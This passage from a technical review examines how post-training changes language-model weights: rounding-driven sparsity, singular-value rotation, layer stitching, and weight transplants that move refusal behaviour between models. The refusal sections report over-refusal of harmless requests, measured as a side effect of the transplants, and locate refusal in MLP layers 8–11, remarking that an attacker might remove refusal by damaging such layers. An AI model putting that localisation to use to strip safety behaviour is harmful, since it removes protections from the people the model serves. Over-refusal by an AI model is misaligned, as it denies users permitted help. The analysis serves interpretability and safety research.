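| Eurus 2 7B | Qwen | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |

SimPO, a version of DPO without the frozen copy, changed 11% of Mistral's weights and 24% of Llama's at the looser tolerance, and 41% and 29% respectively at the stricter one. Nearly 30% of Mistral's weights therefore changed by less than 10⁻⁵. BF16 can store such a small change only for weights below about 0.002, so Mistral must have many weights that small, whose changes the looser tolerance doesn't count.

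Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a weight as changed only if it differs by more than 0.1% of its own size. Neighboring BF16 values always differ by more than that, so the test counts every stored change.

### Direct tests of rounding

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the same updates in several number formats while training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO. On average, one step changed 99.5% of the weights in FP32, 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer spacing than BF16), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Only the format differed, so rounding can turn a dense update into a sparse one. These figures are for single steps, so they aren't comparable with counts over a whole run.

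In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) applied one GRPO recipe to three sizes of Qwen2.5, to Llama 3.2 3B and to Gemma 3 4B. In every model, about 99% of BF16 weights stayed the same at each step, although about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' view that training leaves roughly 70% of the weights untouched.

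At the recipe's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a single update usually changes only weights smaller than about 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in these five models are larger than that, which accounts for most of the sparsity. Raising the learning rate made more weights change, as expected if rounding causes the sparsity, and Zhu and colleagues found the same in their experiment. Both groups also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which sparsity mostly or entirely disappeared when training used FP32 throughout.

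In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) used 64 logic puzzles to test whether the changes lost in rounding to BF16 matter. One optimizer step raised the accuracy of an FP32 model from 17% to 84%. The version rounded to BF16 was still at 19% after three steps. This is only one task, but it shows that changes too small to appear in a BF16 comparison can together have a large effect on behavior.

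Rounding could also explain the subnetwork experiment more simply. Mukherjee and colleagues mostly froze weights whose BF16 values were the same before and after full training. Freezing them would barely change the rounded model used during training, so training only the remaining weights should produce a model much like the one produced by training them all.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small updates accumulate in the FP32 master copy and should eventually become large enough to survive rounding. They think the structure of the pretrained weights also steers training toward certain positions. They compared one layer across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, about 58% changed in both, while chance would give about 44%. When they rotated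 a layer's weights without changing its output, the overlap in that layer fell to chance.

That experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small, and small weights move to a new BF16 value most easily, so rounding alone could produce both the overlap and its disappearance after rotation. Repeating the comparison on FP32 weights, with changes ranked by size, would be a better test.

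### Scaling and rotation

Counting weights also ignores how the changes fit together. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* looks for patterns with singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the singular values in Σ are the scaling factors between them. For example, an input along the third column of V gives an output along the third column of U, scaled by the third singular value.

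The paper reports two regularities. Post-training multiplies almost all the singular values by roughly the same number α, and it rotates the input and output directions by nearly the same rotation Q:

Σ_post ≈ α Σ_base, U_post ≈ U_base Q, V_post ≈ V_base Q

The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models derived from it, one instruction-tuned and one distilled to write long chains of reasoning. The paper reports the same patterns in other model families and after reinforcement learning. The main exception is the attention output matrix, whose singular values grow more than those of other matrices in the reasoning models.

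Two experiments test how these patterns affect the model. In one, the researchers replaced the instruction-tuned model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics test rose from 85.1% to 85.6%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. The model therefore kept most of its mathematical ability without its own singular values, which suggests that whatever post-training added to that ability lies mainly in the directions.

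In the other experiment, they reset the input directions of every attention matrix to those of the base model but kept the post-trained output directions. Accuracy fell to zero on all four tests. When they applied the rotation from the output side to the base model's input directions, accuracy recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K and 66.2% on MATH-500, but only to 41.3% on the MMLU knowledge test, where it was originally 48.0%.

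This shows that the two sides have to rotate together. It is weaker evidence that the rotation contains what the model learned, because almost any small change to a matrix rotates both sides together. The earlier matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) has two almost equally strong directions. Adding 0.01 to just its upper right entry changes the matrix by only 0.7%, but rotates its output directions by 22.4 degrees and its input directions by 22.6. Resetting the input side alone would change the matrix by about 39%, so it's no surprise that a model breaks when this happens in every attention layer.

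The paper contrasts these results with a model pretrained on different data, in which the two sides do not rotate together. But that model differs from the base model far more than a post-trained one does, so adding random noise of the same size as the real weight update would be a fairer comparison.

Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in Qwen3 8B and 14B barely changed the largest singular values and rotated the main directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The size of the update may explain this too. For a given gap between singular values, a smaller update cannot rotate the directions as far, and in the 14B runs, SFT used 50 times the learning rate of reinforcement learning.

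### Differences between families

Miahi and Belilovsky made the best-controlled comparison of families here. Using the same training recipe for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, they found almost no difference in the share of weights that change per step. They tested only reinforcement learning on mathematics, in models of up to 7B parameters that were already instruction-tuned. Zhu and colleagues also found similar striped patterns of changed weights in Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

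In most other comparisons between families, the training method differs too. Tülu 3 8B left 81% of its weights unchanged and Eurus 2 left 77%, but the first is a Llama model trained with DPO on general preferences and the second is a Qwen model trained with PRIME on mathematics. The two SimPO models share a method, but which one changed more depends on the tolerance for counting a weight as unchanged. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning have a similar problem, since the learning rate usually differs along with the method. Olmo 3 would be a good model for separating the effects of method and learning rate because it has a public checkpoint after each stage. Anyone with the training code could rerun SFT and RLVR from the same checkpoint at the same learning rate, then compare the FP32 weights.

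## Moving refusal into another model by copying MLP weights

Researchers can test which weight changes make a model refuse with a weight transplant. They copy some of the weights of a model that refuses harmful requests (the donor) into a related model that answers them (the recipient), then count how many requests the modified recipient refuses. This is a more direct test than measuring how large a weight update is or how many weights it changes, because researchers can't tell from either one which changes cause refusal.

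A study from August 2026 transplanted weights between models in two pairs. In the Qwen-based pair, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of it. In the Llama pair, the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the recipient is an unaligned model with the same architecture. In both pairs, copying MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying attention weights, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 seemed to matter most. The detailed results of the two pairs were much less similar.

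### MLPs against attention

The harmful requests come from three sets. AdvBench is a list of plainly harmful instructions, while TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one. For each pair of models, the researchers kept 30 requests per set that the donor refused and the recipient answered. A hybrid that behaves like the recipient should refuse almost none of the 30, and one that behaves like the donor should refuse almost all of them.

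| Requests refused, of 30 | Qwen-based, all MLPs | Qwen-based, best four-layer MLP block | Llama, all MLPs | Llama, best four-layer MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 7 | 21 | 2 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 1 |

On AdvBench, copying the MLP weights restored 27 refusals in the Qwen-based pair and 17 in the Llama pair, while copying all the attention weights restored 10 and none. In every comparison, copying the MLPs restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention.

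The researchers repeated the test on the Qwen-based pair with 100 harmful requests. They also used 100 harmless requests, chosen by a similar rule, to check whether the hybrids refused too often.

| Weights copied from the donor | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
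| First half | 24 | 4 |
| Second half | 44 | 7 |
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |

These results are hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' inference that post-training in Qwen2.5 7B works by changing attention. RealSafe-R1-7B was trained differently, but if its refusals depended mainly on changed attention weights, copying those weights should have restored more than 8 of 100.

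The comparison favors the MLPs, though, because they are much larger. In the Qwen-based model, they hold about 5.7 billion weights and attention holds about 0.82 billion. A four-layer MLP block has about 0.81 billion, so the single-block transplants allow a comparison at about equal size. On AdvBench, copying attention restored 10 refusals, as many as the best block and more than the block average of 6.7. On the larger set, it restored 8, while the best three blocks restored 13, 11 and 8 and the others between 4 and 7. The MLPs hold most of the refusal that can be transplanted, but attention did about as well for its size in this pair.

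Four different transplants all scored 8, so it is also unclear how much effect any of them had. The researchers sampled replies at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can refuse a request in one run and answer it in another. Even without a transplant, the recipient would probably refuse some of the requests it answered during selection if it were run again. Rerunning the unmodified recipient on the 100 requests would measure how often this happens. This random variation can't explain the score of 61 for the MLPs, but it might explain much of the 8 for attention.

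### The choice of layers 8 to 11

To locate refusal within the MLPs, the researchers divided the layers into blocks of four, which gave seven blocks in the Qwen-based model and eight in the Llama model. They then used greedy selection. They copied each block separately, kept the one that restored the most refusals, and repeatedly added whichever remaining block gave the best combination until all the blocks were in place. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, one for each combination of two model pairs and three sets of requests.

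Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six comparisons, but the margins were tiny. In the Qwen-based pair, they beat the next block by 7 refusals to 6 on TwinPrompt and by 10 to 9 on AdvBench, and tied with four other blocks at 3 on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, they won by 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 on the first two benchmarks, and no block restored any refusals on SGXSTest. Something other than the number of harmful requests refused must have settled the two ties.

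Another test in the study shows how much these counts vary by chance. The researchers tried the block orders from the three searches on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The three final hybrids are the same model, because the order doesn't matter once all the blocks are in place. In the Qwen-based pair, that model refused 3, 3 and 6 of the same 30 requests. Since runs of one model can differ by three refusals, a difference of one between two blocks means very little.

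The evidence for the Qwen-based pair is better when the sets are combined. Layers 8 to 11 restored 20 of 90 refusals, compared with 15 for the next best block, and they also restored the most on the larger set, with 13 of 100 compared with 11. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks produced a total of four refusals in 720 attempts. Three of the four came from layers 8 to 11, but these numbers are too small to show where refusal is stored.

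The results from these two models also don't show whether the layer number or the relative depth matters, because layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) lie at similar relative depths in both. They are 29–43% of the way through the 28 layers of the Qwen-based model and 25–38% of the way through the 32 layers of the Llama model. Testing a deeper model, such as the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B, would separate the two possibilities. Its layers 8 to 11 end a quarter of the way through, while the relative depth found in the smaller Qwen-based model corresponds to about layers 14 to 20.

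### What differs between the two pairs

In the Qwen-based pair, copying the MLP weights from the second half of the network restored 44 of 100 refusals, nearly twice as many as copying the first half, even though the best single block is in the first half. The search on the larger set chose layers 8 to 11 and then added the three blocks from layer 16 to layer 27. In the Llama pair, copying the second half restored almost no refusals.

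The pairs also differ in how the blocks combine. In the Qwen-based pair, copying the seven blocks one at a time restored a total of 25 refusals on TwinPrompt, 17 on SGXSTest and 47 on AdvBench, compared with 19, 17 and 27 when all the MLPs were copied together. The separate blocks therefore account for the whole effect, with some overlap. In the Llama pair, the blocks restored almost no refusals separately (3, 0 and 1 in total), but copying all the MLPs together restored 21, 4 and 17.

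This could be a real difference between Qwen and Llama, but the pairs aren't matched well enough to show that. The Qwen recipient, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to follow a chat format and to reason before the safety training that produced RealSafe-R1-7B, so donor and recipient differ mainly by that one round of training. The Llama donor is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to the hosting company Featherless' model page, *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025). Meta had already trained that parent to refuse harmful requests, so an unaligned recipient is presumably not the donor's direct parent. If the recipient is the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the transplanted weights carry all of Meta's post-training as well as the later safety tuning.

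That alone might explain the contrast. A late layer from RealSafe-R1-7B receives nearly the same input as in training, because the recipient's early layers are close to the donor's. A late Llama layer may depend on activations that the unaligned recipient doesn't produce. Repeating the experiment with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B would make the training histories more comparable.

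### Blocks that seem to reduce refusal

In five of the six searches, adding another block from the donor reduced the number of refusals at least once. The largest drop in the Qwen-based pair was on TwinPrompt, where refusals fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven. On the larger set, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with seven. The researchers conclude that the blocks interact and that copying some of them can work better than copying all of them.

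Greedy selection would produce some of these drops even if the blocks didn't interact. At every step but the last, it keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be inflated by chance. The last step has only one option, so its score isn't inflated in this way. This effect could easily explain a drop from 64 to 61. The drop from 24 to 19 is more suggestive of an interaction, but it is still a net change of only five replies.

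The evidence that blocks interact is stronger where refusals rose. In the Llama pair, the search on TwinPrompt added layers 20 to 23 last, and they raised the refusal count from 12 to 21, the largest gain of any step. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers lowered the count from 8 to 4. The order of greedy selection is therefore a poor guide to a block's importance. A defender who protected only the first few blocks selected would have missed the one that contributed most on TwinPrompt.

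The researchers also copied single layers within the best block of the Qwen-based pair. Copying layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three sets, compared with 7, 3 and 10 for the whole block. Copying layers 8 and 9 together restored only 2, 3 and 2. These counts are low enough that noise could explain most of the pattern.

### Refusing harmless requests

Copying the MLP weights also transferred the donor's mistaken refusals. With all MLPs copied, the Qwen-based hybrid refused 33 of the 100 harmless requests. The researchers picked requests likely to expose over-refusal, so 33% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. On OR-Bench, the same hybrid refused between 10% and 20% of requests.

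Copying the second half of the network gave a better balance, with 44 refusals of harmful requests and only 7 of harmless ones. Copying all the MLPs gave 17 more refusals of harmful requests but 26 more of harmless ones. The Llama hybrid refused none of the 5 harmless requests from TwinPrompt and 3 of the 18 from SGXSTest, but these sets are small.

### Instruction following in Llama

Sun and colleagues, who found larger relative weight changes in Llama's MLPs than in its attention, also copied single attention heads and single MLP neurons from instruction-tuned Llama models into the corresponding base models. The behavior they studied was following a checkable instruction, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters.

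One neuron rarely changes a whole answer, so they measured an internal signal. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one layer. If F is the similarity between a model's residual stream and this average difference, the score of a component c is

E(c) = [F(base with c copied in) − F(base)] / [F(instruction-tuned) − F(base)]

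For example, if F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron, that neuron restores a quarter of the missing signal. The researchers also did the corresponding activation patching, giving the base model a component's output from the instruction-tuned model instead of the component's weights.

In Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching singled out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights singled out MLP neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads in the instruction-tuned model badly damaged its ability to write in capitals, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of that ability. Copying the early neurons' weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons create a signal for the instruction, middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output.

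To check this account, they traced which earlier neurons supplied each of the 20 most important heads. On average over six instructions, 34–37% of the traced neurons had also been found by copying weights, and the share was 54–57% for the best-matching head. These figures hardly varied between Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. The 2,000 neurons found for one instruction usually restored that instruction better than the other five, so they were not a general store of instruction following.

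This experiment has an advantage over the refusal study because every recipient is the donor's true base model. It also explains how a head can be essential without storing what post-training added, if it passes on a signal that changed neurons produce. But the method favors neurons, because it copies all of a neuron's input and output weights but only a head's query and output matrices. Sun and colleagues leave out the key and value matrices because several heads share them in newer Llama models. If post-training changed what a head attends to or copies by changing those matrices, the test would miss it.

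The search for neurons is also approximate. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model, so the researchers normally rank neurons by a gradient estimate, which takes less than half a minute. The estimate found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. It scores each neuron with the rest of the base model unchanged, so it would miss weights that only work together, as the Llama blocks seem to do for refusal.

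### Reasoning changes different layers in different models

If post-training tended to change a fixed part of the network, training for other abilities should mostly alter similar layers across models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layers that reasoning training alters most in six sets of models. Each set contains a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model with the same architecture. Three sets come from Ministral 3, a family of small Mistral AI models.

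They measured change in the models' internal states rather than in their weights. They recorded activations at 11 points in each layer while a model read mathematics problems, and calculated how similar the activations were between each pair of points. They used these similarities to place each layer on a scale, and looked for a run of neighboring layers that had moved furthest between the base and reasoning models. They then copied those entire layers, including attention, from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one. The table gives the change in accuracy on 87 problems from the MATH-500 test and on AIME 2024.

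| Model | Most altered layers | Relative depth | MATH change, points | AIME 2024 change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 62–96% | +3.8 | +9.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 74–94% | +0.8 | +7.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 40–55% | +3.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 43–68% | +0.8 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 52–67% | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 47–72% | +6.9 | −1.9 |

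The layers differ even among the three Ministral models, which share a developer and a sequence of training methods. The most altered layers of the 14B model end before those of the 8B model begin, by both layer number and relative depth. None of the six spans includes layers 8 to 11. One of the reasoning donors is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the recipient in the refusal study, so in that model the layers most altered by reasoning training don't overlap with the best block for adding refusal.

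Some of the variation comes from the method. Lee and colleagues include a layer in the span if its movement exceeds a set share of the maximum, and the choice of share can change the result. For Llama, a share of 60% gives layers 1 to 28, while 90% gives layers 15 to 19. They used 85% for Llama, to keep the transplant small, and 70% for the other models. When they compared the reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models, the three Ministral spans moved to the first 14 layers and no longer overlapped the original ones.

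The transplants independently support the choice of layers. In all 18 combinations of model and test, copying the chosen layers gave higher accuracy than the average for equally long runs of layers elsewhere. The recipient also still solved 92% of the problems it could solve before, compared with 82% for runs that did not overlap the chosen one. Choosing layers by the size of their weight change worked worse in all 18 cases, by 7.1 points on average. Across the layers of a model, the size of the weight change was essentially uncorrelated with the movement of the internal states (median correlation −0.014).

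A successful transplant doesn't show that the donor depends on the copied layers. Lee and colleagues copied layers 13 to 18 of UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on medicine, into its instruction-tuned parent, which raised the parent's accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Replacing the same layers of UltraMedical with the parent's did not lower its accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. A model that refuses might likewise keep refusing without the layers copied from it. Researchers would have to copy the recipient's weights into the donor to learn whether an attacker can remove refusal by damaging layers 8 to 11.

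Whether a layer works in another model can also change during training. Lee and colleagues copied layers from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B's supervised reasoning training into its base model. On its own, the base model solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. It solved 42.3 with layers 24 to 30 from the checkpoint at 8,000 steps, but only 12.3 with the same layers from the end of supervised training. By then, the late layers probably relied on changes to the earlier ones, which the base model lacks.

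## Combining one model's early layers with another's late layers

Zhou joins the early layers of a base model or its post-trained descendant to the late layers of either one, to measure how much changes in late layers depend on changes in earlier ones. This upstream dependence is how much larger an effect the descendant's late layers have when they follow its own early layers than when they follow the base model's.

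The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer that aligned their internal states. Even networks trained from different random initializations could be joined this way with little loss in performance. Joining a base model to its post-trained descendant doesn't require the extra layer, because post-training leaves their internal states in nearly the same coordinates.

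### The four-cell test

Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt until their most likely next tokens differ. At that position, the descendant prefers one token, t⁺, and the base model prefers another, t⁻. The score of any combination of layers is how strongly it favors the descendant's token:

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

Here U is the residual stream that the early layers produce, and L is the set of late layers that receives it. Each can come from the base model (B) or the descendant (D), which gives four cells. Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect on the base model's early state and another on the descendant's:

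Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

Upstream dependence is Δ_D − Δ_B. A value near 0 means that the late change works equally well on either state.

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 600 prompts and a boundary at about 60% of each model's depth. On average, switching to the instruction-tuned model's late layers added 0.759 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.439 when they followed the instruction-tuned model's. The difference, 1.680 logits, is the upstream dependence. In the first case, the late layers had about 31% of their full effect.

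Keeping the late layers fixed and changing the early ones gives the same number, because both versions equal Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B). The test therefore shows that the two halves of the descendant work better together, but not which half depends on the other.

It doesn't single out a layer either. Dependence was positive in all five families at every boundary Zhou tried, averaging 1.67 logits at 40% depth, 1.80 at 50%, 1.15 at 80% and 0.34 for the last layer alone.

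Part of the effect could come from scale. Suppose the descendant's late layers double every difference between logits. If the descendant's early layers raise the score by 1 logit when combined with the base model's late layers, they raise it by 2 when combined with the descendant's. That gives an upstream dependence of 1, even though the descendant's early and late layers are not specially suited to each other.

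Token ranks help check this, because doubling all the logits leaves their order unchanged. The descendant's late layers moved its preferred token into first place in 22.3% of cases on the base state and 51.3% on its own state. The average improvement in the token's rank differed much less, at a factor of about 1.7 on the base state and 2.0 on its own. This may hide some of the difference, because a token already near the top has little room to rise. All three measures show some dependence on the incoming state, but the size of that dependence varies between them.

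The dependence also varied with the choice of token, and was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements between the two models as at their first disagreement.

### Five families and seven descendants of Llama

Zhou also applied the test to seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, using a different set of 1,400 prompts.

| Post-trained model | Base model | Prompts | Upstream dependence (logits) |
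|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 600 | 1.253 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Qwen2.5 32B | 600 | 1.302 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B Base | 600 | 1.464 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | OLMo 2 7B | 600 | 1.847 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 600 | 2.534 |
| OpenMath2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | −0.535 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | 1.391 |
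| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | 1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | 1.646 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | 1.732 |
| Tülu 3 final | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,400 | 2.202 |

The five families range from 1.253 to 2.534, and the seven Llama descendants from −0.535 to 2.202. Since the seven share a base model, their differences must come from later training. I think the numbers are too fragile to conclude that the training recipe matters more than the family, even though the range is wider among the descendants.

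The two comparisons use different prompts. The smaller set covers conversation, formatting and safety, and the larger set adds factual, reasoning, style and easy questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is in both comparisons, and its score changes from 1.253 to 1.570.

The wide range among the Llama descendants also depends on two unusual models: OpenMath2, a mathematics specialist, and the SFT version of Tülu 3, an intermediate checkpoint. The other finished models span only 0.81 logits, less than the 1.28 logits between the five families. The gap between families also changes with the examples used. On the examples that Zhou used to vary the boundary, the five families ranged from 0.54 to 3.16 logits at the same 60% depth, almost as wide a spread as among the seven descendants.

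The recipe can change upstream dependence a great deal, but these comparisons can't show how much the family adds, because every family in the first comparison also has its own recipe.

The three Tülu checkpoints suggest that dependence builds up during post-training, with the largest rise after DPO. Zhou does not attribute the increases to the individual methods. Caution is warranted because the test evaluates each checkpoint where it first departs from the base model, so the three checkpoints may be tested on different tokens.

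### The OpenMath2 exception

Late layers can change a lot without needing a large change in the layers before them, as in OpenMath2. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits on the base model's state and 3.275 on OpenMath2's own, so upstream dependence was about −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already supply what the late layers need for mathematics.

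Some other kinds of training also make late layers depend little on early ones. In small training runs, Zhou trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B further on code and another on biomedical text. Both scored within 0.02 of zero on the general prompts. On prompts from their own fields, the code model scored 0.03 and the biomedical model 0.28.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found a related split between kinds of behavior. They used LoRA to teach 12 tasks to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then swapped the key-value cache, which stores the results attention uses to draw on earlier tokens, between each fine-tuned model and its unmodified parent. One model therefore processes the prompt and the other writes the reply, whereas Zhou divides the computation between early and late layers.

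With the fine-tuned model's cache, the parent often answered in German or refused harmless requests, although its own weights had not changed. Skills such as extracting records as JSON mostly did not transfer, and the fine-tuned models kept most of those skills when given the parent's cache for the prompt. The results were similar in all three models, so the kind of behavior seems to have mattered more than the model family. With full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate, the models relied less on their own cache.

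### The same answers with different cues

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes upstream dependence, so Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how prompts specified the answer format. Both models in a pair learned to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One learned from ordinary instructions that named the format, and the other from invented codes, such as "::DAX::", that the base model had never seen. Zhou trained three pairs with LoRA on each of two base models, using a different random seed for each pair.

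| Base model | Seed | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The invented codes increased upstream dependence by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama, with an increase for every seed. Both versions used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, and their weight updates were similar in size. Zhou's explanation is that the base model already connects an instruction such as "answer in JSON" with the right format, while the late layers can't use an invented code until the fine-tuned early layers have linked it to a format.

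The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Within each base model, the largest shift is more than three times the smallest. The size also depends on the token used for comparison. When Zhou scored only the logit of the correct token, the shift in Llama hardly changed, but in Qwen it fell from 5.56 to 2.15, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero.

This experiment also compares the families better than the released models do, because Qwen and Llama learned from the same examples. With familiar instructions, average upstream dependence was 0.92 in Qwen and −4.86 in Llama. With invented codes, it was 6.49 in Qwen and −0.68 in Llama. The gap between the models was 5.8 logits with familiar instructions and 7.2 with invented codes, larger than the change in either model when the cue changed. The models also differ in size, and their logits may not be on the same scale,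 but the result suggests that the base model matters.

A negative value can arise when the early and late changes have the same effect. If the fine-tuned early layers already determine the right format, changing the late layers adds little. The same late change adds more when the early layers come from the base model.

### Late layers or early layers

Two other studies point to the last part of the network. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) converts the residual stream after each layer into a next-token prediction and measures its distance from the model's final prediction. Instruction-tuned models settle on their final prediction later than base models do. In five families, copying late MLPs from the instruction-tuned model into the base model increased the distance near the end of the network by 0.34 nats, while copying early or middle MLPs slightly reduced it. Copying the base model's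 late MLPs into the instruction-tuned model reduced the distance by 0.51 nats, more than twice the reduction from copying the middle ones.

Gemma and Qwen showed the largest effects. When Gemma 3 4B received its base model's late MLPs, the unmodified model's replies won 94.7% of blind comparisons on assistant-style prompts, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%. Late MLPs clearly matter for how this model responds, but the distance measure is biased toward them because it covers the part of the network where they act directly. In a further check, moving the post-trained model's late MLPs into the base model had an effect of 0.07 nats, indistinguishable from zero, while the reverse swap still had a large effect. This fits the four-cell result that late layers lose much of their effect without the early layers they were trained with.

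*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the middle layers were stable and the final layers were highly sensitive in models from 1B to 32B parameters.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a much larger role for early and middle layers in OLMo 2 7B and in Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model. In one task, the models judged whether a German textbook summary was written by a person or an AI. In another, they judged whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", was true. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which measures how well they separate the two classes. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means the model tends to rank the classes the wrong way round.

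Supervised fine-tuning made both models worse at judging authorship and much better at judging negated statements. Laubrock joined the first 8 or 12 of Apertus's 32 layers from one checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other, and the table shows the results.

| Early layers | Late layers | Authorship, first 8 layers | Negation, first 8 layers | Negation, first 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
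| base | base | 0.43 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| base | SFT | 0.59 | 4.15 | 1.33 |
| SFT | base | −0.50 | 1.21 | 4.15 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | 4.15 | 4.15 |

For authorship, the result depends on the first 8 layers. The model keeps its ability when these come from the base model and the other 24 come from the fine-tuned checkpoint, and loses it when the sources are reversed. In OLMo 2, using the first 6 fine-tuned layers was enough to produce the whole decline. On a set of short chat messages, however, using early base layers could remove most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but using the first 8 fine-tuned layers could not produce that effect.

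For negation, both hybrids that reach the maximum score of 4.15 have the fine-tuned versions of layers 9 to 12. Counted from 0, these are layers 8 to 11, which is also the block that restored the most refusals in the weight transplants. The tasks and models differ, so this may be a coincidence. In OLMo 2, the improvement in negation came from somewhere in layers 9 to 16.

Both attention and MLPs contributed to the change in authorship judgments. Restoring only the base model's attention in the first 8 layers of Apertus raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.17, and restoring only the MLPs raised it to 0.18. Restoring both raised it to 0.59, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. In the first 16 layers of OLMo 2, by contrast, restoring only the MLPs recovered almost all of the lost performance, and restoring only attention recovered less than half.

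The fine-tuned models still had the information they needed, because linear classifiers trained on their internal states could separate human from AI summaries very well, with a median d′ of 3.70. Fine-tuning changed how the models used that information to answer. At layer 16, swapping the internal states at the summary had no effect in either model, while swapping those at the question and answer cue after the summary transferred the change.

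The two models were less alike on negation. In OLMo 2, the states for the statement itself carried up to 82% of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, they never carried more than 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the words after the statement. The same kind of training can therefore improve the same judgment at different places in two models.

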